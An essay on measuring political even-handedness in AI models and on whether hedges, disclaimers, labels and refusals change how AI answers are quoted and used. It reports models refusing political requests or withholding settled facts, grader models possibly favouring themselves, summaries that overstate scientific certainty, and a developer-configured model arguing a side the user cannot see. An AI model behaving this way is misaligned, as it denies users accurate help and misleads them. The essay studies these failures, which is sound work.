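Suppose one prompt asks a model for a persuasive essay arguing that the Democrats' healthcare policies are better, and a second prompt asks for the same essay in favor of the Republicans' policies. The model answers the first with three detailed paragraphs, and the second with a few bullet points and a warning that many experts disagree.

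The grader first judges even-handedness by comparing the depth, engagement and strength of evidence in the two answers. The test uses the probability the grader gives to each possible verdict, so the grader doesn't have to write one out. If it gave "even-handed" a probability of 0.2 and the pass mark were 0.5, this pair would fail. Next the grader checks whether each answer acknowledges the other side. Only the Republican essay does, in its warning. Finally, the grader looks for refusals and finds none, since the model attempted both essays.

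If the model had written three detailed paragraphs for each party, the pair of essays would probably have passed. The pair could have passed even if half of the figures in both essays were false.

Anthropic compared six models, but did not give all of them a system prompt.

| Model | Even-handedness | System prompt in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | No |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Yes |
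| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 89% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Yes |

Anthropic considered the top four models about equal. Its own models had the advantage of a system prompt with instructions to be even-handed, and GPT-5 might have done better with similar instructions. However, Gemini came first without such instructions.

Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged the other side in 46% of its answers, Sonnet 4.5 in 35%, Grok 4 in 34% and Llama 4 in 31%. Llama 4 refused most often, 9% of the time, while Grok 4 hardly ever refused.

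According to the news site Tokenfeed, Anthropic reported 95% and 96% for its latest models in an update before the 2026 elections. These figures are nearly the same as in 2025.

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) reported newer results for OpenAI, but it measured how well models follow the whole Model Spec rather than political bias. The test used 596 prompts. GPT-5 Thinking graded each answer five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and an answer passed if its median grade was at least 6. GPT-5.4 Thinking passed 87% of the time and GPT-4o 72%. The highest score, 89%, went to the grader, GPT-5 Thinking. This may be a coincidence, but a different grader would have made the result easier to trust. Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously.

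### Can a model grade a model?

Researchers have found that language models can be biased in favor of themselves, so Claude is not an ideal judge of Claude. It did score Gemini and Grok slightly higher than Claude models, which is evidence against simple favoritism. Anthropic also tried other graders, and GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 about the even-handedness of individual pairs 92% of the time. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed with one another only 85% of the time.

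Models do grade more consistently than people, as Anthropic says, but consistent graders can share a mistake, particularly if they learned from similar text. Some of the human disagreement may also be informative. If a Democrat and a Republican disagree about whether two essays are equally strong, that is a reason to doubt that the pair is neutral, and agreement between two models would not reveal the problem.

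The graders disagreed about Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check on 250 prompts in which GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers even though one of them sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Claude was stricter about this, so Llama's low score depends partly on the choice of grader.

How fair a model appears also depends on the test. Meta said in April 2025 that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2% of questions on debated topics and gave answers with a strong political lean about as often as Grok. In Anthropic's test, Llama refused 9% of requests and scored 30 points below a newer version of Grok. Both companies may have reported their results correctly, since they used different questions and definitions. A politician could cite Meta's result to argue that Llama is fair, or Anthropic's to argue that it is biased.

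### What equal treatment leaves out

Suppose one prompt asks what research supports the view that humans have caused most of the recent warming, and another asks the same about the view that they haven't. A truthful model would have far more to report for the first, so it should fail a test that requires similarly strong evidence in both answers. A model could pass by exaggerating the weaker case. Anthropic's even-handedness tasks include requests to evaluate evidence and to name supporting research, and on some topics a perfect score would suggest false balance. Anthropic also tells Claude to be accurate, but the even-handedness scores don't measure whether it is.

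An overall score also doesn't show which side the failures favored. If 94% of 1,350 pairs pass, 81 fail. Those 81 could favor the left and the right equally, or the model could have written the better answer for the same party every time.

The topics tested are mostly American. OpenAI tested conversations in US English and says early results suggest that the same types of bias appear in other regions. That seems likely, since a model can give opinions or one-sided coverage in any language, but it might not score equally well on caste quotas in India. Anthropic says it did not assess international politics.

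Both tests also leave out some situations in which slant is likely. Anthropic graded single replies to short prompts, so its results don't cover a user who argues with Claude for an hour. OpenAI excluded answers that rely on web search, although partisan websites can slant those answers even when the model itself has no lean.

Users in the study that Stanford GSB described saw more slant than the companies' scores might suggest. The company tests could still be right, because a model can help both parties equally well with their essays and still lean left when a user asks an open question.

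### Neutrality as a selling point

Early in 2025 OpenAI removed a reference to "politically unbiased" models from a policy document, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI updates policy, removes reference to 'politically unbiased' model*. A spokesperson said that objectivity remained a core principle. President Trump later ordered federal agencies to buy only ideologically neutral models. By October OpenAI had published a report on bias that opened by stating that ChatGPT "shouldn't have political bias in any direction".

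Anthropic published its test five weeks after OpenAI's. Fortune (2025) described Anthropic as highlighting its neutrality while the administration intensified its campaign against "woke AI". The trade publication The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* argued that Anthropic was moving Claude into line with current political demands. As evidence, it quoted a trait Anthropic uses in training, respect for "the importance of traditional values and institutions".

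In Anthropic's text, that sentence continues "alongside more progressive viewpoints", which The Decoder's quotation leaves out. Anthropic also says it has trained models on such traits since early 2024, before Trump returned to office. Anthropic may well have timed the publication for political or commercial reasons, but the quoted trait is poor evidence that it changed Claude to please the administration.

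Companies have a good reason to publish even-handedness scores, because customers want to know whether a model will treat them fairly. A good score is some evidence that it will, and is a reasonable reply to someone who dismisses every answer from that model as propaganda. But political users usually want to show that a particular answer is right, and the score is of little use for that.

Suppose a model writes an equally persuasive essay for or against rent control, whichever the user requests. A campaigner who requests the essay in favor will get it whether or not rent control is a good policy, so the fact that the model wrote it is no evidence about whether the policy is good. The more even-handed a model is, the less its arguing for one side counts as evidence for that side. The essay itself may contain good evidence, but readers would have to check that for themselves.

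xAI calls Grok "truth-seeking". The phrase describes an aim, but it also suggests that the model has looked for the right answer instead of writing what the user requested. To rely on Grok for a claim about crime rates, a user would need to know how often it is right about them.

A score may not apply to the version of the model a politician uses. Anthropic tested Claude with the system prompt from its own apps, but other companies that build on Claude can replace that prompt and configure the model to reflect their own values. In an example from OpenAI's Model Spec, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. When a user asks whether it believes in affirmative action, the model answers no and argues against it. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. It generally allows such customization outside ChatGPT, though some forms of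 intentional deception violate its usage policies.

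## Do hedges and disclaimers change how an answer is used?

A chatbot might hedge within its answer about a new tax by starting with "I'm not sure, but", and a disclaimer in small print below the answer might warn that AI can make mistakes. Readers may take no notice of these warnings, or may notice them but leave them out when repeating the answer to others. Experiments with AI have mostly tested whether readers take notice. The best evidence on whether people leave warnings out when repeating information comes from health journalism.

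### Hedges in the first person

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, asked 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no questions about medicine. Some answered without AI, and the rest saw answers from an AI search engine. The researchers chose questions so that the AI got four right and four wrong. For one group, some of the AI's answers began with words like "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". For another, some began with the more impersonal "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers added these hedges at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was wrong.

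People who saw first-person hedges agreed with the AI 75% of the time, compared with 81% in the group without hedges, and they got 73% of the questions right instead of 64%. The impersonal hedges had smaller effects, which chance could explain. Most of the gain came from questions that the AI got wrong. On those, the group without hedges got 33% right and the first-person group got 48%. But people without any AI got 65% right, so the first-person hedges undid only about half of the harm from the wrong answers.

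Hedges should help more if they appear only on errors. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration*, a 2026 experiment, people accepted 59% of an AI's wrong statements without a hedge and 34% with one. Acceptance of correct statements barely changed. The researchers then used a measure of the AI's own uncertainty to place the hedges, and 69% of the hedged statements were wrong. Acceptance of these hedged errors fell less, from 57% to 41%, and that drop could be due to chance. Acceptance of correct statements that were hedged by mistake fell from 87% to 49%.

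Models don't yet place hedges well by themselves. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that 75% of the wrong answers in its tests contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40% of the time, so the lack of a hedge was little reason for confidence. Some of the questions left out information that a model needed to answer them. Models attempted 471 answers to such questions but mentioned the gap or said what they had assumed in only 27. A political question like "Should immigration be cut?" also leaves out information that a model needs to answer it.

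### Ranges and vague words

Many political claims involve a number, and readers react differently depending on how it is hedged. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which British readers were told that 101,000 more people had come to the UK from the EU in 2017 than had left. Some also saw a range of 68,000 to 132,000. Others read that the exact figure was uncertain and could be higher or lower.

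Trust in the number averaged 3.90 on a seven-point scale without a hedge and 3.28 with the verbal hedge. The range had no significant effect. Neither hedge made people trust the civil servants behind the figure any less. People who disliked immigration trusted the figure less from the start, but reacted to the hedges much as everyone else did. Across four experiments, verbal hedges lowered trust in the numbers by 0.55 standard deviations and ranges lowered it by 0.15. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues found a similarly small effect of ranges when they tested Covid-19 statistics with more than 10,000 participants (*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, 2023).

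Some loss of trust is reasonable, since a reader who learns that a figure could be off by a third should rely on it less. But readers didn't seem to make much use of how wide a range was. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range around an unemployment figure, people found the figure about equally uncertain. Words such as "estimated" and "around" had no detectable effect. So when a model writes "around 101,000", most readers probably won't notice the hedge.

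### Labels and warnings

Some lawmakers want labels on AI-written text. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message in favor of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing. About 95% of those who got the AI label believed that AI had written the message.

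The messages raised support for the policies by almost 10 points out of 100, and the labels made no significant difference. The estimated gap between the AI label and no label was 0.11 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96, which rules out a large effect but not a small one. The word "expert" may have offset some distrust of AI, and the researchers chose issues on which few people had firm opinions. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of earlier research, describes mixed results. In some experiments people judged an argument less persuasive if they thought an AI had written it, but people can rate an argument poorly and still change their minds because of it.

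Warning people that an AI may try to persuade them has had much larger effects. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), models argued with 3,208 Americans about housing or one of 15 other political questions, usually against the person's view. Beforehand, some participants read that language models "can be 'prompted' to persuade or manipulate" and may emphasize one side of an issue. These warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). Also disclosing which side the AI would argue for made no detectable difference.

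DiGiuseppe and Robison tested a general notice that described bias as unintended, and it had no detectable effect. Orchinik and Rand's warning, which did have an effect, described a possible intention to manipulate. This difference may explain the results, but the experiments also used different topics and models. To find out, someone would have to test both texts on the same conversations.

Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in trust in generative AI as a whole. They did not test whether the warning makes people better at telling good arguments from bad ones. If it makes people resist both equally, it protects them from a manipulative chatbot but also makes an accurate one less useful.

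### Disclaimers and sources

Medical disclaimers have almost disappeared from AI answers. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, report that 26.3% of language models' answers to medical questions included a disclaimer in 2022, and 0.97% did in 2025. At that rate, even users who ask risky questions rarely get a warning, though models improved during those years and fewer warnings may have been justified.

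It isn't clear how much users lose without disclaimers. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, showed 52 people short texts with a disclaimer in small type, in bold, in a banner or not at all, and found no significant difference between the four versions in how much people said the disclaimer had influenced them. This is weak evidence, partly because the sample was small and partly because people rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12 out of 5 even when there wasn't one, compared with 3.40 for the bold version. The ratings therefore can't have measured its influence very well. Some participants took disclaimers as a sign of honesty and trusted the text more.

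Sources may be more useful than disclaimers, because readers can check them. *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models*, an experiment with 308 people, found that explanations made people rely more on an AI whether it was right or wrong. When the AI gave sources, people relied less on its wrong answers.

Models often mention authorities without linking to them. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied 368,644 answers from real conversations. By their count, 31.9% referred to research, experts or some other authority, while 1.33% included a web address. The gap is large even allowing for two limitations. A small check suggested that only about two-thirds of the references to authority were genuine, which would lower the first figure to about 21%. The records also didn't preserve every source that users saw on screen.

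In the conversations Biswas and Lin studied, users questioned hedged answers slightly more often than unhedged ones. Relative to the number who simply carried on, 10% more users asked for support after a hedged answer, and 4% more disputed it. The study was observational, so the hedges may not have caused the difference. Models probably hedge more on difficult questions, and users might want to check those answers anyway.

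### Caveats in health news

Health journalism is a good place to study what happens to caveats, because researchers can compare a scientific paper with its press release and the news stories that follow. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) made this comparison for 462 press releases from leading British universities and 668 news stories. When a press release overstated a causal claim, 81% of the related stories did too, compared with 18% when it didn't.

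Journalists often repeated exaggerations that came from the universities themselves. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* also reports that press releases rarely contain caveats to strong claims. *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) notes that the earlier research found no sign that exaggerated press releases attracted more coverage.

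In a trial published in 2019, Rachel Adams and colleagues worked with nine press offices on 312 press releases. They suggested rewording the main claim to fit the evidence (for example, writing that a food "may" reduce a risk) or adding a statement that the study couldn't establish cause and effect. When a press release contained such a statement, about 20% of news stories included one, and otherwise practically none did. Rewording the main claim worked better. When the claim in the press release fit the evidence, about two-thirds of news stories also made a claim that fit, compared with 39% otherwise.

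However, press offices didn't always follow the suggestions, and the difference was much smaller when the groups were compared as originally assigned. Some of the effect may come from which studies the press officers chose to describe carefully. The trial found no evidence that caution reduced their coverage. Press offices can also change their habits. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, reported a decline in overstated causal claims after the first study.

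### When an AI writes the summary

People increasingly use AI to summarize texts, and a summary may omit the limits on a claim before anyone quotes it. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. Most of the models stated conclusions more broadly than the studies justified, even when instructed to be accurate. The three worst did so in 26% to 73% of cases.

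In a direct comparison with human-written summaries, AI summaries had 4.85 times the odds of containing a broad generalization. If 10 in 100 human-written summaries contained one, about 35 in 100 AI summaries would.

Newer models still change how certain a claim sounds. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked models to rewrite 397 one-sentence scientific findings as if for the *New York Times*. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 56% of the findings, GPT-5.4 changed 46% and Gemini 3.5 Flash changed 70%. Claude and Gemini more often made claims stronger, while GPT-5.4 more often made them weaker. By the same measure, human-written news texts about the findings differed in certainty from the originals 24% of the time, though their writers knew more about the studies and had other aims.

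These rates are approximate because another AI model judged which sentence sounded more certain, and human judges often disagreed about the same pairs. In a further test on five mostly smaller models, Belem and colleagues added instructions to preserve the meaning and certainty and not to invent anything. These instructions removed most of the tendency to exaggerate, but about 40% of the rewrites still sounded more or less certain than the original.

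A statement about conflicting values can disappear too. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed a text about data privacy through a chain of 100 AI agents, each of which had to share the important parts with the next. The text gave three views and said every approach involved trade-offs. After 100 steps, fewer than one of the three views remained on average, by a keyword count, and only 59% of the texts still mentioned a trade-off. Most of the loss of views came in the first 20 steps, although an answer rarely passes through 100 models. In another test, which used a news article, hedges began disappearing at the first step.

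The chains also made overconfident texts more cautious. Ten texts about artificial sweeteners, ranging from very tentative to absolutely certain, all ended up moderately confident. That improves an exaggerated claim but misrepresents one that was rightly tentative or certain. People nevertheless rated the resulting texts as more credible than the originals.

### False balance and manufactured doubt

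Hedging a well-established fact also misleads people, so more hedging isn't always better. Climate reporting is the usual example. In "Balance as Bias" (2004), Maxwell and Jules Boykoff examined 636 articles on global warming published in four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to human activity and natural variation as causes, although most climate scientists had come to accept that humans were contributing.

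*The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) attributes false balance largely to journalists' wish to let audiences form their own opinions. That wish is respectable, but it causes problems when journalists apply it to questions that evidence has settled.

The psychologist Derek Koehler showed in 2016 that false balance can mislead even readers who have the correct numbers. He told participants how many economists on a panel agreed or disagreed with various statements. Some participants also read a comment from one economist on each side, and they were less able to tell which issues the economists largely agreed on and which divided them. An AI answer that correctly states the level of agreement could have the same effect if it then gives one argument for each side.

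Language models may be less prone to false balance than one might expect. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested whether models resort to false balance when a user sounds skeptical of a scientific consensus, and concluded that this wasn't their main failing. But it does happen, as in Grok's answers about climate change in May 2025.

Doubt can also help people who want to prevent a decision. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe how American tobacco companies paid for research and publicity that made the dangers of smoking look unsettled. One company wrote in a 1969 memo, "Doubt is our product." A few prominent scientists with links to the industry, including the physicist Frederick Seitz, later disputed the evidence on climate change. Many of their statements were true, because scientists always have more to learn. But they misled the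 public by suggesting that governments shouldn't act until every question had an answer.

Some opponents of genetically modified crops, many of them on the left, have argued similarly. In 2015 a group of critical scientists published a statement that there was no scientific consensus on the crops' safety, and campaigners cited it. The US National Academies concluded the next year that the evidence did not show the crops on sale to be less safe to eat than conventional ones. The critics may have been sincere, unlike the tobacco companies. But both arguments from scientific uncertainty needed a further premise about how much certainty a government should have before it acts.

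### What refusals cost

A model can avoid both false certainty and false balance by refusing to answer, but users dislike this. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 people rated a series of replies from an AI. They liked correct answers best but preferred false answers to refusals, even though they rated the false answers less accurate than the correct ones. An explanation made occasional refusals more acceptable but didn't help when refusals were frequent. Refusals also didn't lead people to consider the AI's other answers more accurate.

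The researchers left out political questions, on which some people might prefer a refusal to an answer they dislike. But a refusal can withhold a settled fact, as America.gov's did when users asked who won the 2020 election. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* similarly argues that an AI that never changed anyone's political views would have to hide the facts most likely to change them.

### One answer written four ways

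In 2019 the US House of Representatives passed a bill to raise the federal minimum wage from $7.25 an hour to $15 by 2025. The Congressional Budget Office, which makes nonpartisan forecasts for Congress, estimated that a $15 minimum would raise the pay of 17 million workers and put 1.3 million others out of work. It gave a two-thirds chance that between about zero and 3.7 million people would lose their jobs.

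Suppose someone had asked a chatbot at the time whether the bill should become law. The table shows four invented replies and how each side could use them.

| Version | Reply | Use by a supporter | Use by an opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare verdict | "Yes, it should become law." | Quotes all of it | Quotes all of it as proof that AI is biased |
| Verdict with a disclaimer | "Yes, it should become law. AI can make mistakes, so check important information." | Quotes the first sentence | Quotes the second sentence to dismiss the first |
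| Facts with value premises | "Supporters hold that higher pay for about 17 million workers justifies putting perhaps 1.3 million others out of work (the likely range is zero to 3.7 million), while opponents hold that it does not." | Quotes "higher pay for about 17 million workers" | Quotes "putting perhaps 1.3 million others out of work", or just "3.7 million" |
| Refusal | "I can't take sides on political issues." | Says the AI is hiding the benefits | Says the AI is hiding the job losses |

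A disclaimer hardly changes how a bill's supporter can use an AI model's favorable verdict, because the verdict is a complete sentence that the supporter can quote without it. If the model had answered "no", an opponent could have quoted that just as easily. A refusal to answer supports neither side, but it tells the user nothing about the bill.

The third reply doesn't prevent selective quotation. In 2019 opponents of the bill often cited the 3.7 million, which was only the upper end of the range, and supporters cited the 17 million. A range may help readers, but it also gives campaigners a more dramatic number to quote. Still, neither side could present half of this reply as the AI's verdict without changing its meaning, and anyone who found the original could respond by quoting the other half of the sentence.

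With a small change in wording, the reply could have begun "The bill is worth passing if you think", and a supporter could have quoted the first five words as a verdict. The invented reply also simplifies the dispute. Many supporters doubted that the bill would cost many jobs, and some opponents thought the government shouldn't set wages at all. Including these views would make the answer fairer, but also longer, so people would be more likely to shorten it.

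A user who wants an answer without hedges can usually get one. *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) asked models for yes-or-no answers with brief explanations. The models gave a balanced reply instead in at most 11% of cases for any topic and model. The rate was usually zero, with abortion and LGBT rights the main exceptions.

None of these studies compared the four kinds of reply, so the design advice behind the third one is only partly tested. Experiments support giving a numerical range and providing sources, although they used official statistics, not AI answers. The trial with press offices gives some support for putting the caution into the claim itself, but it tested uncertainty about causes, not value premises. A value premise might also be more likely to be kept when the answer is quoted if it were in the same sentence as the claim, but this is an inference from that trial and from the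 history of scientists' warnings.

Researchers could test this directly by giving supporters and opponents of a policy one of the four replies at random and asking them to write a post for their own side. They could then count how many posts kept the value premise, and ask people who read only the posts what they thought the AI had said.
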